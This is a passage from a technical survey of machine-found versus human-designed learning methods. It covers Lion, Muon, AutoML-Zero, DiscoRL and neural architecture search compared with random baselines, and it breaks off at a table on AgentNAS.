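In these tests, Lion needed at most 5% more text than AdamW to reach the same loss, and sometimes less. Its disadvantage grew with model size. Semenov and colleagues, who trained about 2,900 models in a separate comparison, found that Lion did poorly with small batches and much better with large ones. They attribute this to the sign function, which discards the size of the gradient and so makes Lion sensitive to noise. In a small batch, noise can turn a small positive average negative, and Lion then takes a full step in the wrong direction. Chen and colleagues had seen the same pattern on ImageNet, where the best batch size was 256 for AdamW and 4,096 for Lion.

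For language models, then, Lion performs about as well as a well-tuned AdamW. However well AdamW is tuned, Lion still uses less memory, because it stores one extra number per weight instead of two. To train ViT-B/16 with large batches, Chen and colleagues needed 16 chips with AdamW and eight with Lion. Lion's steps were also 2 to 15% faster, which could make up for needing slightly more text.

### The theory that came afterwards

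The search produced no explanation of why Lion works. In *A Lyapunov Analysis of the Lion Optimizer*, Liu recalls that he and his students at first did not believe Lion was the right algorithm and tried hard to find variants with a better theoretical basis. He titled one slide "Should we trust a randomly discovered algorithm?" Their answer appeared in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization* (2023).

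At each step, Lion subtracts η·(sign(c) + λ·w) from a weight w. The sign term is never larger than 1 in magnitude, so λ·w outweighs it whenever w is larger in magnitude than 1/λ. For example, Chen and colleagues used λ = 10 for ViT-B/16 with strong augmentation, which makes the bound 0.1. For a weight of 0.15, λ·w is 1.5, so the sum in brackets is either 2.5 or 0.5, and the weight shrinks in both cases. Lion therefore drives every weight into the range from −1/λ to 1/λ and minimizes the loss within that range.

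To show that Lion approaches a minimum, the group needed a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls throughout training. The loss itself can rise for a while because momentum can carry the weights uphill, like a ball rolling through a valley. But friction steadily reduces the ball's total energy, which is the energy from its height plus the energy of its motion. For ordinary momentum, the corresponding quantity is the loss plus half the squared momentum. The group found a more complicated one for Lion, which falls as long as the steps are small enough.

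The proof also works if the sign function, which is the slope of the absolute value, gives way to the slope of another convex (bowl-shaped) function K. Each choice of K gives a different optimizer, and the theory specifies in advance which constraint or penalty that optimizer will impose on the weights. The group calls this family Lion-K. Liu also describes work on a distributed version of Lion, in which machines training a network together exchange single bits instead of full numbers.

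People learned this principle from a machine's result, and it applies to optimizers the search never tried. It identifies the problem each optimizer in the family solves, but not which one will train a language model fastest.

### Muon and the reasoning behind it

A layer's weights form a matrix, with one row for each output and one column for each input. AdamW and Lion compute the change to each weight separately. Muon, introduced for hidden layers in *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024), computes the change to the matrix as a whole.

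A matrix can stretch some input directions more than others. Suppose the momentum for a tiny layer is the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). It turns the input (1, 1) into (3, 3), a stretch of 3, and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, a stretch of 1. Muon keeps the directions but sets every stretch to 1, an operation called orthogonalization, which here gives the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Lion's sign function would turn all four entries into 1. The resulting matrix doubles (1, 1) and turns (1, −1) into (0, 0), so the weaker direction disappears from the update.

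According to the NVIDIA report *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), orthogonalization reduces the dominance of the strongest directions, so the layer can also learn in directions where the gradient is weak. People had worked out much of this earlier. Shampoo, an optimizer from 2018, keeps running averages of statistics of the gradient's rows and columns. Without the averaging, its update is exactly the orthogonalized gradient.

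Computing the stretches exactly at every step would be slow, so Muon uses an approximation called the Newton–Schulz iteration. It scales the matrix down so that no stretch is larger than 1, then applies a fixed formula five times, using only matrix multiplication and addition. With the coefficients in *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026), each pass turns a stretch s into 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. After five passes, a stretch of 0.95 ends up at about 0.75 and a stretch of 0.01 at about 0.70. Neither reaches 1, but the larger stretch, which started at 95 times the smaller, is now less than 10% larger.

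The theory that people developed to understand Lion, a machine-found optimizer, also helps explain Muon, a hand-derived one. If K is the sum of all the stretches of a matrix, the Lion-K formula orthogonalizes the momentum. The bound 1/λ then applies to the largest stretch of each weight matrix instead of to each weight. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) develops this account and models its convergence proof on the earlier one for Lion.

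### How large Muon's gain is

Jordan and colleagues claim that Muon uses training data over 30% more efficiently and adds less than 3% to computing time. They also report that it improved the speed record for training a small GPT-2 language model by a factor of 1.35. Wen and colleagues measured a similar speedup over a well-tuned AdamW in small models, but it shrank from 1.4 times at 0.1 billion weights to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. The larger models trained with Muon did no better on language tasks than those trained with AdamW. Wen and colleagues extrapolated that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights.

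Larger experiments have not shown such a reversal. Khona and colleagues trained one model with 30 billion weights, 3 billion of them active for each piece of text, and another with 72 billion, 8 billion of them active. Muon reached a lower training loss than AdamW on both, but the test scores were mixed. On the larger model, where Muon used batches twice as large as AdamW's, Muon averaged 63.5 on coding against AdamW's 59.0, but 80.8 on maths against 84.0. On the smaller model, with equal batches, Muon averaged 82.5 on maths against AdamW's 79.7, and both averaged 62.2 on coding.

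The prediction and the later results come from different conditions. Khona and colleagues used batches of at least 25 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and report that AdamW gets worse as batches grow while Muon does not. Large batches are useful in practice because they allow more chips to work at once. But Khona and colleagues set the step sizes by a rule instead of tuning each optimizer separately, so poor settings may explain some of AdamW's decline. Muon's advantage probably persists in large models, especially with large batches, but nobody has yet measured it there with tuning as careful as Wen and colleagues used.

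At the other extreme, Akhtar and colleagues tested very small models on a single chip. With equal data, Muon had a lower test loss than AdamW in all 20 paired comparisons. With equal time, Muon did better on images, but AdamW did better on language. In the Muon code they used, the optimizer took 56 to 70% of the training time, compared with 6 to 9% for AdamW. Wen and colleagues cite work showing that a good implementation can keep Muon's overhead below 10%, so the slowdown mostly affects small models and unoptimized code.

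Muon is nevertheless now used at large scale. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a variant of it to train Kimi K2, a large language model released in 2025. NVIDIA has added Muon to Megatron-LM, its software for training large models, and PyTorch now offers it as a standard optimizer.

### Whether Muon's lead favours derivation

On language models, Muon has beaten AdamW by a modest margin and Lion has only matched it. The search that found Lion could not have found Muon, so this difference is limited evidence that human reasoning works better than search. The functions available to the search worked on each number separately or treated a whole matrix as one long list, and none multiplied two matrices. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the search space lacked the functions needed for advanced optimizers of this type and favoured optimizers similar to popular ones.

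A fairer comparison is between Lion and hand-designed optimizers that also treat each weight separately. Wen and colleagues found that, after proper tuning, all of these performed similarly to AdamW, with an average speedup below 1.2, while optimizers that use whole matrices reached about 1.3 on models of up to half a billion weights. By this measure, Lion is typical of its group, and the difference between Lion and Muon is mostly a difference between the groups. The ranking is not settled, though, because in tests by Semenov and colleagues, the two best optimizers at 720 million weights, AdEMAMix and MARS, both treat weights separately. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to batch sizes and tuning.

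Comparing Lion with Muon also leaves out the failures of program search and of derivation by hand. Sophia, which people derived from Newton's method, was claimed to double training speed, but Wen and colleagues found no significant speedup for models under half a billion weights. An earlier machine search produced PowerSign and AddSign, and both did worse than AdamW in Chen and colleagues' tests. Nobody has counted how many derivations and how many searches failed, so one success of each kind cannot show which method succeeds more often.

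The case shows how much the choice of search space matters. People chose to treat the weights as a matrix, and most of this evidence suggests that choice helped more than anything the search found while treating them as separate numbers. Adding matrix multiplication to the space would in principle let the search find Muon, but it would also make the space larger and many candidates slower to test. Even in the smaller space, two million random programs had failed to match AdamW.

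## Learning rules found from scratch: AutoML-Zero and DiscoRL

The search that found Lion started from copies of AdamW, and people had already supplied the network and the gradients. Two other Google projects started with much less. AutoML-Zero (2020) evolved whole learning algorithms from empty programs. DiscoRL (2025) used gradient descent to turn a randomly initialized neural network into a learning rule, without comparing rival candidates.

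### How AutoML-Zero searches

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) represents each candidate as a program with three functions. Setup runs once and can put starting values in memory. Predict receives an example, such as the numbers that make up a photograph, and must write its prediction to a fixed place in memory. Learn then receives the correct answer and can change anything in memory. The system alternates between Predict and Learn on the training examples, then scores the program by running only Predict on validation examples.

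A program that fits a line through the origin needs only one weight, w. Setup sets w to zero, Predict computes w·x, and Learn adds 0.1·(y − w·x)·x to w, where y is the correct answer. If x is 2 and y is 6, the first Learn step raises w from 0 to 1.2 and the prediction from 0 to 2.4. This is gradient descent, but the search space doesn't label w as a weight or the change as a gradient. The search has to find the operations and put them in a working order.

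Each line of a program applies one of 65 operations. The team allowed only operations that people typically learn by high school, such as addition, sines and multiplying a vector by a matrix. They left out derivatives and all machine-learning concepts.

AutoML-Zero's evolutionary loop is close to the one that later found Lion, but it usually copied the best of ten randomly chosen programs, while Lion's search copied the better of two. It could also alter a program by replacing a whole function with random lines. In most tasks, a program had to tell apart two of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, with each photograph compressed from 3,072 numbers to at most 256. One processor core could get through 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second because the tasks were small and the search stopped weak programs early and checked for duplicates.

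Good programs are extremely rare in this space. The team measured this on an easy problem, fitting a linear function, which they simplified further by fixing the number of lines and allowing only the necessary operations. About one random program in 10 million beat a hand-written linear model. For other simple problems, the rate was as low as one in 10^12. Evolution succeeded five times as often as random search on the linear problem, and its advantage grew on harder problems. Evolution can build on a program that is only partly right, whereas random search must get every line right at once.

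### What evolved

In the best-known result, the search rediscovered a two-layer neural network trained by backpropagation, which computes gradients by working backwards from the error. Real and colleagues generated data with random two-layer networks and searched for programs that reproduced their outputs. When they scored candidates on data from a single network, the evolved program contained that network's weights as constants. When they used many networks, up to 100, no fixed constants could fit them all, and the search produced a program that learned the weights.

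This search allowed only the operations that such a network needs and fixed the number of lines to match a known solution, so it tested whether evolution could assemble a known algorithm from the right parts. The program it found also simplifies backpropagation. In exact backpropagation, the change to a second-layer weight is proportional to the output of the hidden unit that feeds it, but the evolved program checks only whether that output is positive. If the error times the step size is 0.1 and the hidden unit's output is 3, the weight should change by 0.3, but the program changes it by 0.1. The direction is still correct, which was enough for the program to learn.

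For the main experiments, the team removed these restrictions and ran the search on 10,000 cores. A run usually took five days, equivalent to about 137 years on a single core. In 13 of 20 runs, the resulting program beat a hand-designed two-layer network on pairs of classes that the search had not used. The team then tuned the best program's constants and tested it on full-size data, giving the hand-designed models the same total compute for tuning. The table shows accuracy in percent at telling two classes apart.

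| Data | Linear model | Two-layer network | Evolved program |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.65 | 82.22 | 84.06 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 59.58 | 85.14 | 88.12 |
| ImageNet, reduced size | 76.44 | 78.44 | 80.78 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 97.90 | 98.21 | 98.60 |

The gain on CIFAR-10 is more than ten times the reported variation between training runs, and it carries over to three other datasets, so it is unlikely to be luck. But a two-layer network was a weak baseline by 2020. The evolved program misclassified 16% of images when choosing between two classes, while the GELU network that Hendrycks and Gimpel trained in 2016 misclassified fewer than 8% when choosing among all ten. AutoML-Zero's search space could not express any technique that works on a batch of examples, or convolution, which applies the same small set of weights across an image.

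The best program adds noise to its input, multiplies pairs of inputs, and rescales each gradient to length 1. It makes its final predictions with the sum of all the weight matrices from training, which gives the same classifications as their average. Ablations confirmed that these features helped, but people had already published similar techniques.

The search also adapted to its tasks. Starting from the two-layer network with only 80 training examples, it added noise inside the network, a known remedy for scarce data, in eight of 30 runs. It never did so in 30 runs with 800 examples. When training had to be short, all 30 runs produced a step size that shrank over time, compared with three of 30 when training was longer. With ten classes instead of two, 24 of 30 runs computed the step size from the average of the weights, though Real and colleagues don't know why this helps.

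People still chose the tasks, the operations, the loop that presents one example at a time, and the division of memory into single numbers, vectors and matrices. Some of these choices helped the search considerably. For example, the operations include a step function that returns 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. This is a high-school function, but it is also the derivative of ReLU, and the evolved backpropagation program uses it as that derivative.

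People also had to adapt the programs to new tasks. A program might use the square of some vector as its step size because that happened to be a good value on the search tasks. Someone then had to find that line and replace it with a tunable constant.

### How DiscoRL learns a rule

DiscoRL concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and tries to collect as much reward as possible. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so it needs an update rule that turns its experience into changes to its weights. DQN, a human-designed rule, trains a network to predict the total future reward of each action. Suppose the agent predicts 5 for an action, receives a reward of 1, and then predicts 6 from the next situation onward. If the rule discounts future reward by 1%, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 6 = 6.94, and the update moves the prediction from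 5 towards 6.94. Using one prediction in the target for another is called bootstrapping.

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind replaced such formulas with a neural network, the meta-network. It takes as input a short stretch of play, including the agent's outputs and rewards, and produces targets for the agent. Some targets are for the agent's action probabilities. Others are for extra predictions whose meaning the researchers left undefined, so the meta-network can determine what the agent should predict as well as how it should learn. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) had trained an earlier rule of this kind on simple tasks such as grid worlds.

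The meta-network starts with random weights, so its targets are useless at first. A large population of agents learns from these targets, each in its own environment. The system then estimates how well the agents perform and works backwards through their recent updates to find how each meta-network weight affected the result. This "meta-gradient" is the effect of the meta-network's weights on an agent's weights multiplied by the effect of the agent's weights on its expected reward. Suppose that raising one meta-network weight by 0.01 raises an agent's weight by 0.02, which raises the expected reward by 0.06. The first effect is 0.02 / 0.01 = 2 and the second is 0.06 / 0.02 = 3, so the meta-gradient is 2 × 3 = 6. Because it is positive, the system increases the meta-network weight.

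The searches for Swish and Lion, like AutoML-Zero, used only scores, and a score doesn't show which part of a candidate to change. DiscoRL's meta-gradient shows which direction to change every weight in the rule. Testing a small change to each weight separately would take a million training runs for a rule with a million weights, while working backwards through one set of runs gives the slope for every weight. DiscoRL therefore isn't brute force, even though it uses a great deal of computation.

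Following gradients also has disadvantages. The rule must change smoothly with its weights, so the method cannot insert or delete a line of code as AutoML-Zero does. It moves in small steps between similar rules, so it can miss a much better rule that is very different. The backward calculation covers only a limited window of updates, so it can also miss benefits that appear later.

### The published results

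Oh and colleagues trained one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary of their article in *Nature*, Disco57 scored 13.86 on these games, higher than any earlier published rule. This figure is an interquartile mean, the average after dropping the highest and lowest quarters of the scores.

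The rule had trained on these games, so its results elsewhere are better evidence of transfer. It beat the published methods on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. Without hand-made subtasks, it reached third place on the leaderboard of a 2021 contest in NetHack, a complex dungeon game. A second rule, Disco103, trained on ProcGen and a set of 3D tasks as well as the Atari games. It did about as well as the first rule on Atari and better on every other benchmark in the main comparison. It also reached human level in the survival game Crafter and came close to the best system, MuZero, in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, though it had trained on neither.

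Training Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 cores of Google's TPUv3 chips, or 14 years on a single core. Disco57 took about half as much computation. The best Atari rule appeared after roughly 600 million steps per game, equal to about three ordinary training runs per game. The search therefore used a lot of hardware but relatively few experiments, and people designing a rule by hand could easily run as many.

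### Tests by other researchers

DeepMind released its code and the Disco103 weights, but no outside group appears to have repeated the discovery or the Atari evaluation at full scale. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) tested Disco103 with much smaller agents on six tasks. The agents made 4 million decisions per task, and on the four Atari games they read the console's memory instead of the screen. The table gives average scores over five agents, with an untrained meta-network for comparison.

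| Task | Untrained rule | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −498.7 | −97.2 | −82.5 |
| LunarLander | −184.6 | 93.7 | 188.2 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150.0 | 219.8 | 297.1 |
| Q*bert | 160.8 | 873.6 | 409.0 |
| Seaquest | 74.9 | 440.5 | 388.5 |

Disco103 did worse than DQN on four of the six tasks, and its lead on Seaquest was smaller than the variation between agents. On Breakout it hardly improved on the untrained rule, even though its training included that game. These results suggest that the rule's advantage depends on the kind of agent and the length of training. They don't contradict the published results, which used large networks and much longer training.

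Gaspard also ran a small version of the discovery process, using 16 artificial games generated by random neural networks. In a single run, the resulting rule beat its untrained version on all 26 games tested but lost to DQN on most of them. The method can therefore improve a rule at this scale, but it is unknown whether it can produce a competitive one.

Settings outside the rule can also create an apparent advantage. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) trained agents on Catch, a simple game in which a paddle catches a falling ball, then reversed the effect of the actions. On a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect play scores 1, Disco103 averaged 0.52 more than DQN after the change. But DQN was still learning from a large store of experience collected before the change. When Luo made DQN's store the same size as Disco103's, DQN led by 0.09. After a different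 change, which moved the reward, Disco103 still led by 0.07 with stores of equal size.

Tests with several agents gave mixed results too. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) trained pairs of agents to cook together in the game Overcooked. With unfamiliar partners, agents trained by Disco103 averaged 9.96, compared with 2.99 for agents trained by MAPPO, a human-designed method. In a short navigation task, however, a team trained by Disco103 improved only because the partner did. When paired with the partner's untrained version, the trained agent scored 0.12 less than before training.

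### Whether DiscoRL is an exception

DiscoRL is at least a partial exception to the pattern of machine-found components bringing only small gains, limited to the setting where they were found. Swish and Lion brought no clear gain on language models, whereas Disco57 beat published methods on games it had never trained on. However, a method can rank first by a narrow margin, and comparisons with published scores may not separate the effect of the rule from the effects of the network and its settings. Until someone repeats the large evaluation with equal tuning, the evidence that the rule works broadly is stronger than the evidence for how much it improves on other methods.

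The result supports the view that narrow search spaces and proxy tasks that need little compute partly explain small gains. DiscoRL trained on demanding games, and its rules improved as the training environments became more numerous and varied. The result is much weaker evidence for blind trial and error, since the meta-gradient guided every step. People also contributed the important idea of letting the rule set targets for predictions without a fixed meaning, and they designed the agent's other outputs and the form of its updates.

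### What people have learned from the rule

Oh and colleagues found that some of the discovered predictions contain information about upcoming large rewards and how random the agent's future choices will be. Future predictions also affect current targets, so the discovered rule uses a form of bootstrapping. These findings show what kind of information the rule uses, but not how to write a better rule by hand.

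Luo examined the memory that Disco103 carries from one update to the next. With this memory, agents learned Catch well when Luo multiplied the rewards by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. When he erased it after every update, they learned well only with factors from 1 to 1,000. The memory therefore helps the rule adjust to small rewards. This is useful, but people already had explicit methods for handling rewards of different sizes.

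Nobody appears to have reduced Disco103 to a formula, though this has been done for a simpler rule. Luo notes that Discovered Policy Optimisation, a 2022 project, derived a formula by analysing a machine-learned function. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) automates this step by searching for a formula that reproduces a learned rule's outputs. The most accurate formulas consistently trained agents better than those chosen to balance accuracy and simplicity, so a version of Disco103 short enough to understand might lose some performance.

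## Neural architecture search and its random baselines

White and colleagues count more than 1,000 papers on automated architecture search since 2020. Several groups have compared searched architectures with ones drawn at random from the same search space. These comparisons help separate what the search contributed from what its designers had already built in.

### The first systems

Zoph and Le's preprint, *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), used a controller to write architectures one choice at a time, as the later search for Swish did with formulas. For language models, the controller designed the recurrent cell, a small network that updates the model's memory after each word. It tried 15,000 of about 6 × 10^16 possible cells. The best cell lowered perplexity on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, by almost 3.6, to 62.4. On CIFAR-10, a collection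 of photographs, one 39-layer design had an error rate of 4.47%, compared with 3.74% for the best human design.

A year later, *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017) introduced NASNet, which reduced the search space. Good human designs often repeat the same block, so the controller designed only two cells, one that keeps the size of the image and one that halves it. People decided how to stack the copies. The controller made 50 choices, such as which earlier outputs to use and which operations to apply to them. The system then trained the network and measured its accuracy on 5,000 photographs held back from the training set. The space still contained 10^35 architectures, according to White and colleagues.

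Training every candidate from scratch took most of the computation. ENAS (2018) avoided this through weight sharing. It trains one large network that contains every option, and each candidate uses the weights from its part of that network, so candidates with the same operation in the same place share its weights. To score a candidate, ENAS switches off everything the candidate doesn't use and measures the accuracy of the rest.

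DARTS, from about the same time, also shares weights but has no controller. At each connection, it computes a weighted mixture of all possible operations, for example 50% of one, 30% of another and 20% of a third. Gradient descent adjusts these percentages during training, and at the end DARTS keeps the operation with the largest percentage.

The table gives CIFAR-10 figures that Li and Talwalkar (2019) collected in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*. A GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day. AmoebaNet came from an evolutionary search.

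| Network | Search cost (GPU-days) | Weights (millions) | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shake-Shake (human design) | – | 26.2 | 2.56 |
| PyramidNet (human design) | – | 26 | 2.31 (best run) |
| NASNet-A | 2,000 | 3.3 | 2.65 |
| AmoebaNet-B | 3,150 | 2.8 | 2.55 |
| ENAS | 0.5 | 4.6 | 2.89 (best run) |
| DARTS | 5 | 3.3 | 2.76 |

Weight sharing cut the compute needed for a search from thousands of GPU-days to a few. The searched networks in the table were about as accurate as the human designs with roughly an eighth of the weights, and larger versions of NASNet and AmoebaNet had lower errors. On text, the searched design lost its early lead. Zoph and Le's cell had reached a perplexity of 64.0, but an LSTM, a design from 1997, later reached 57.3 with better training and about the same number of weights.

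### How good the best of k random draws is

Lindauer and Hutter recommend two baselines. The first is random sampling, which draws one architecture and keeps it regardless of its score. Its expected result is the average of the search space, so a search that cannot beat it has added nothing beyond the design of the space. The second is random search, run for as long as the system being tested. If a system beats random sampling but not random search, selecting by score was useful, but its method of proposing architectures was no better than chance.

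Random search is stronger than it sounds. If all the architectures in a space are ranked by quality on a line from 0 (the best) to 1 (the worst), a random draw is equally likely to land anywhere on the line. k draws divide the line into k + 1 gaps, and by symmetry each gap has the same average length, 1/(k + 1). The first gap runs from the top of the ranking to the best draw, so on average the best of k draws is in about the top 1/k of the space.

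A random draw from the search space misses the top fraction p of architectures with probability 1 − p, so k draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^k. For 60 draws and the top 5%, this is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. Sixty draws will therefore include an architecture from the top 5% about 95% of the time, whether the space holds a thousand architectures or 10^18.

This calculation only concerns rank, and a high-ranking candidate can still be poor if good ones are extremely rare. The two million random programs in the Lion search had about an 86% chance of including one from the top millionth of the space, but even the best was much worse than AdamW. The calculation also assumes that the scores rank the candidates correctly. If the scores are noisy, the search may choose a candidate that was lucky rather than better, as in the earlier example of 1,000 equal candidates.

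### Searches against random choice

The first architecture searches were compared with weak random baselines. The ENAS team compared its system with a single random architecture, and the DARTS team used the best of 8 random architectures for text and the best of 24 for photographs. Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much computation as DARTS and stopped training weaker architectures early. They trained each architecture for one epoch (one pass through the data), continued the best quarter for four times as long, and repeated this selection up to 300 epochs. This let them test more than 300 architectures for text in two GPU-days and more than 700 for photographs in nine.

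On Penn Treebank, the random search found an architecture with a perplexity of 56.4. The published figures were 56.3 for ENAS and 55.7 for DARTS. Li and Talwalkar could not reproduce the ENAS figure, and the DARTS team had measured 58.6 when it retrained the ENAS architecture. On CIFAR-10, the randomly found architecture had an error of 2.85% in the best of ten training runs, slightly below the 2.89% published for ENAS. It averaged 3.03% over the ten runs, worse than DARTS at 2.76%. On both benchmarks, random search matched ENAS but fell short of DARTS. It also used more computation than the half GPU-day reported for a single ENAS search.

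In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) ran three search systems, ENAS, DARTS and NAO, ten times each and drew ten architectures at random as a baseline. They trained all the architectures in the same way. On text, average perplexity was 60.1 for the random architectures, 59.9 for ENAS, 60.6 for DARTS and 62.0 for NAO, and the best cell in the experiment was a random one.

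On photographs, ENAS and NAO beat random sampling by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points, and statistical tests by Yu and colleagues indicate that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Their conclusion that the searches are no better than random is too strong for this result. But the lead is small for systems designed to find the best architecture.

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, tested eight methods on five image datasets. For each method and dataset, they compared eight searched architectures with eight random ones from the same search space. The searched architectures did worse on average in 13 of the 40 comparisons. Only PDARTS was ahead on all five datasets, by 0.2 to 1.2%.

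### Why the searches gained so little

One reason is that people had already removed most of the bad options from the search spaces. Yang and colleagues drew 214 random architectures from the DARTS space and trained each one fully on CIFAR-10. Accuracy ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%, with an average of 97.03%. On average, the best of 214 draws ranks in the top 0.5%, yet here it was only about half a percentage point better than the mean. Almost any method of choosing from this space, including expert judgement, would therefore have produced only a small gain.

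The operations that DARTS chooses between mattered little. When Yang and colleagues replaced them with a deliberately poor set, accuracy fell by only 0.18 points. They concluded that most of the quality came from the hand-designed layout of the cells, which the search could not change.

Unequal training recipes can hide how little a search contributed. Lindauer and Hutter cite experiments by Yang and colleagues in which better training and a wider network together improved results more than choosing the best architecture did. With the full recipe, the best of eight random architectures reached 98.15%, only 0.25 points below the record at the time. A team that introduces a new search and a better recipe together could credit the search with a gain that came entirely from the recipe.

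Many papers also reported only a single run. Yang and colleagues trained 32 architectures twice with different random seeds, and accuracy changed by 0.13 points on average and by up to 0.39. The new seed reversed the order of about a quarter of the pairs of architectures (Kendall's tau was 0.48, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones). Li and Talwalkar found that none of the 12 conference papers they checked, all introducing new search methods, had released everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

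Few papers included the ablations that would show which part of a system helped. Li and Talwalkar ran one by keeping the shared weights and replacing the proposer with random draws. This system reached a perplexity of 55.5 on text and an average error of 2.85% on photographs, close to the results of DARTS. When they repeated the text experiment with other seeds, perplexity was 56.5, so the exact order of the leading systems is uncertain. Still, the complicated proposers had not clearly outperformed random draws.

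Weight sharing also gave the proposers poor scores to learn from. Yu and colleagues reduced the text space to 32 cells and trained each one separately ten times to find its true quality. The ranking from shared weights was unrelated to the true one, with an average tau of −0.004. In an image space, tau was 0.195, so about 60% of pairs were in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The rankings were also unstable. In *Fitting the Search Space of Weight-sharing NAS with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2020), training the shared weights for another tenth of an epoch reversed the order of about 23% of pairs.

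Yu and colleagues then removed weight sharing, using NAS-Bench-101, a space of 423,624 image architectures based on ResNet and Inception that had all been trained in advance. With shared weights, the best of ten ENAS runs found an architecture that ranked 96,939th, or 22.9% of the way down. The chance that ten random draws would all be worse is (1 − 0.229)^10, or about 7%. When ENAS learned from the true scores instead, its best architecture ranked 4,610th, and the chance rose to 90%. For NAO it rose from 62% to 92%. The inaccurate scores from weight sharing therefore explain much of the proposers' poor performance.

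Shared weights may still be useful for screening many candidates quickly. In Li and Talwalkar's experiments, random search did better with shared weights than with early stopping for about the same total computation. Each architecture took less than a minute with shared weights, compared with 9 to 19 minutes with early stopping. The system trained its four finalists separately before choosing one.

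### Where search beats random choice

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search*, also used NAS-Bench-101. Their random search drew 2,000 architectures and kept the one with the highest validation score, which had an average test accuracy of 93.66%. Choosing the highest of all 423,624 validation scores would give 94.18% on average. One architecture has a test accuracy of 94.32%, but it can't be identified from the validation scores.

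By the formula above, the best of 2,000 random draws ranks about 212th by validation score on average, in the top 0.05% of the space. It was still half a point behind the top-ranked architecture, so a good proposer can improve on random search here. An evolutionary search reached 93.97% with 2,000 architectures and 94.04% with 5,000. These figures are averages over 600 runs, so luck does not explain the lead over random search.

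For their own method, Wen, Liu and colleagues trained 172 random architectures and used the results to fit a small network that predicts an architecture's accuracy from its plan. They then trained only the candidates with the highest predicted accuracy. This matched the evolutionary search's 5,000-architecture result about 23 times faster. Choosing candidates better thus saved much computation, though final accuracy differed by less than half a point.

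A trained controller also beat random choice in *Template-Based Automatic Search of Compact Semantic Segmentation Architectures* (2019), which concerns networks that label every pixel of an image. Twenty architectures from the controller scored higher than 20 random ones, both in the short training runs used for the search and in longer runs. Scores in the short runs predicted those in the longer runs well, so the evaluator did not have the problem that Yu and colleagues found with shared weights. However, the comparison doesn't count the networks that the system trained while the controller was still learning.

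*Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) still describes random search as often matching or beating more structured methods on the same budget. It attributes this to performance usually depending on only a few of the choices. If three choices matter and each has four options, one random draw in 64 gets all three right, but if 20 such choices matter, only about one in 10^12 gets them all right. AutoML-Zero was closer to the second case, and its evolutionary search increased its lead over random search as the problems got harder.

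A similar difference appears in einspace, a 2024 search space that builds networks from basic operations. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) compares results for CIFARTile, a task with four possible answers. The best of 1,000 random einspace architectures had an error of 69.1%, barely better than the 75% expected from guessing. An evolutionary search over 500 architectures reached 39.4%. Some of this lead came from starting the evolutionary search with ResNet-18, a human-designed network that had an error of about 53 to 56% without any search.

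### What reached practice

Architecture search has been particularly useful for networks that must run on small devices. White and colleagues say it has overtaken human designs in settings with limited memory or time. The search space of ProxylessNAS, one of their examples, starts from MobileNetV2, a human-designed network for phones. The search chooses which layers to skip, how large a patch of the image each remaining layer processes, and how much the layers widen internally. These choices give about 6.6 × 10^17 possible networks.

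Wen, Liu and colleagues searched this space for a network that processes a photograph in about 84 milliseconds on a Pixel 1 phone. As a baseline, they trained 256 random networks with about the same speed, then trained the best one for longer. Both their predictor and the ProxylessNAS search found clearly more accurate networks than the baseline. This kind of problem suits search because an automatic test can measure speed directly, and the best compromise between speed and accuracy may differ from one device to the next.

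The search behind EfficientNet (2019), a well-known family of image networks, was much narrower. White and colleagues describe it as varying the network's depth and width and the input image's resolution, while the operations stay fixed. They note that this could be called tuning settings instead of searching for an architecture. In both cases, people supplied the basic design and the search adjusted its proportions.

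### A language model that designs the search space

If much of the result depends on the search space, automating the design of that space could matter more than improving the proposer. Jeong and colleagues built AgentNAS, in which a language model designs the space and a conventional algorithm searches it.

In the first phase, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 examines the data and proposes up to eight architectures at a time, each with a training recipe. The system trains them briefly and reports the scores, which the model uses to plan the next round. After at most 160 tests, the best architecture becomes the seed. In the second phase, the model divides the seed into as many as 20 slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each. This allows about 10^18 combinations, about as many as in the DARTS space. In the third phase, an evolutionary search tests up to 160 of them.

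Jeong and colleagues ran AgentNAS on 17 tasks, including classifying sounds and predicting the results of chess games. It beat the best published result on 11, and the seed alone did so on 10. But these counts come from a single run per task. The group repeated six tasks with ten random seeds each, and the table shows the average errors. The errors are percentages, except for Darcy Flow (predicting how a fluid moves through a porous material), where they are relative errors in thousandths.

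| Task | Best published | Language model's seed | After evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|
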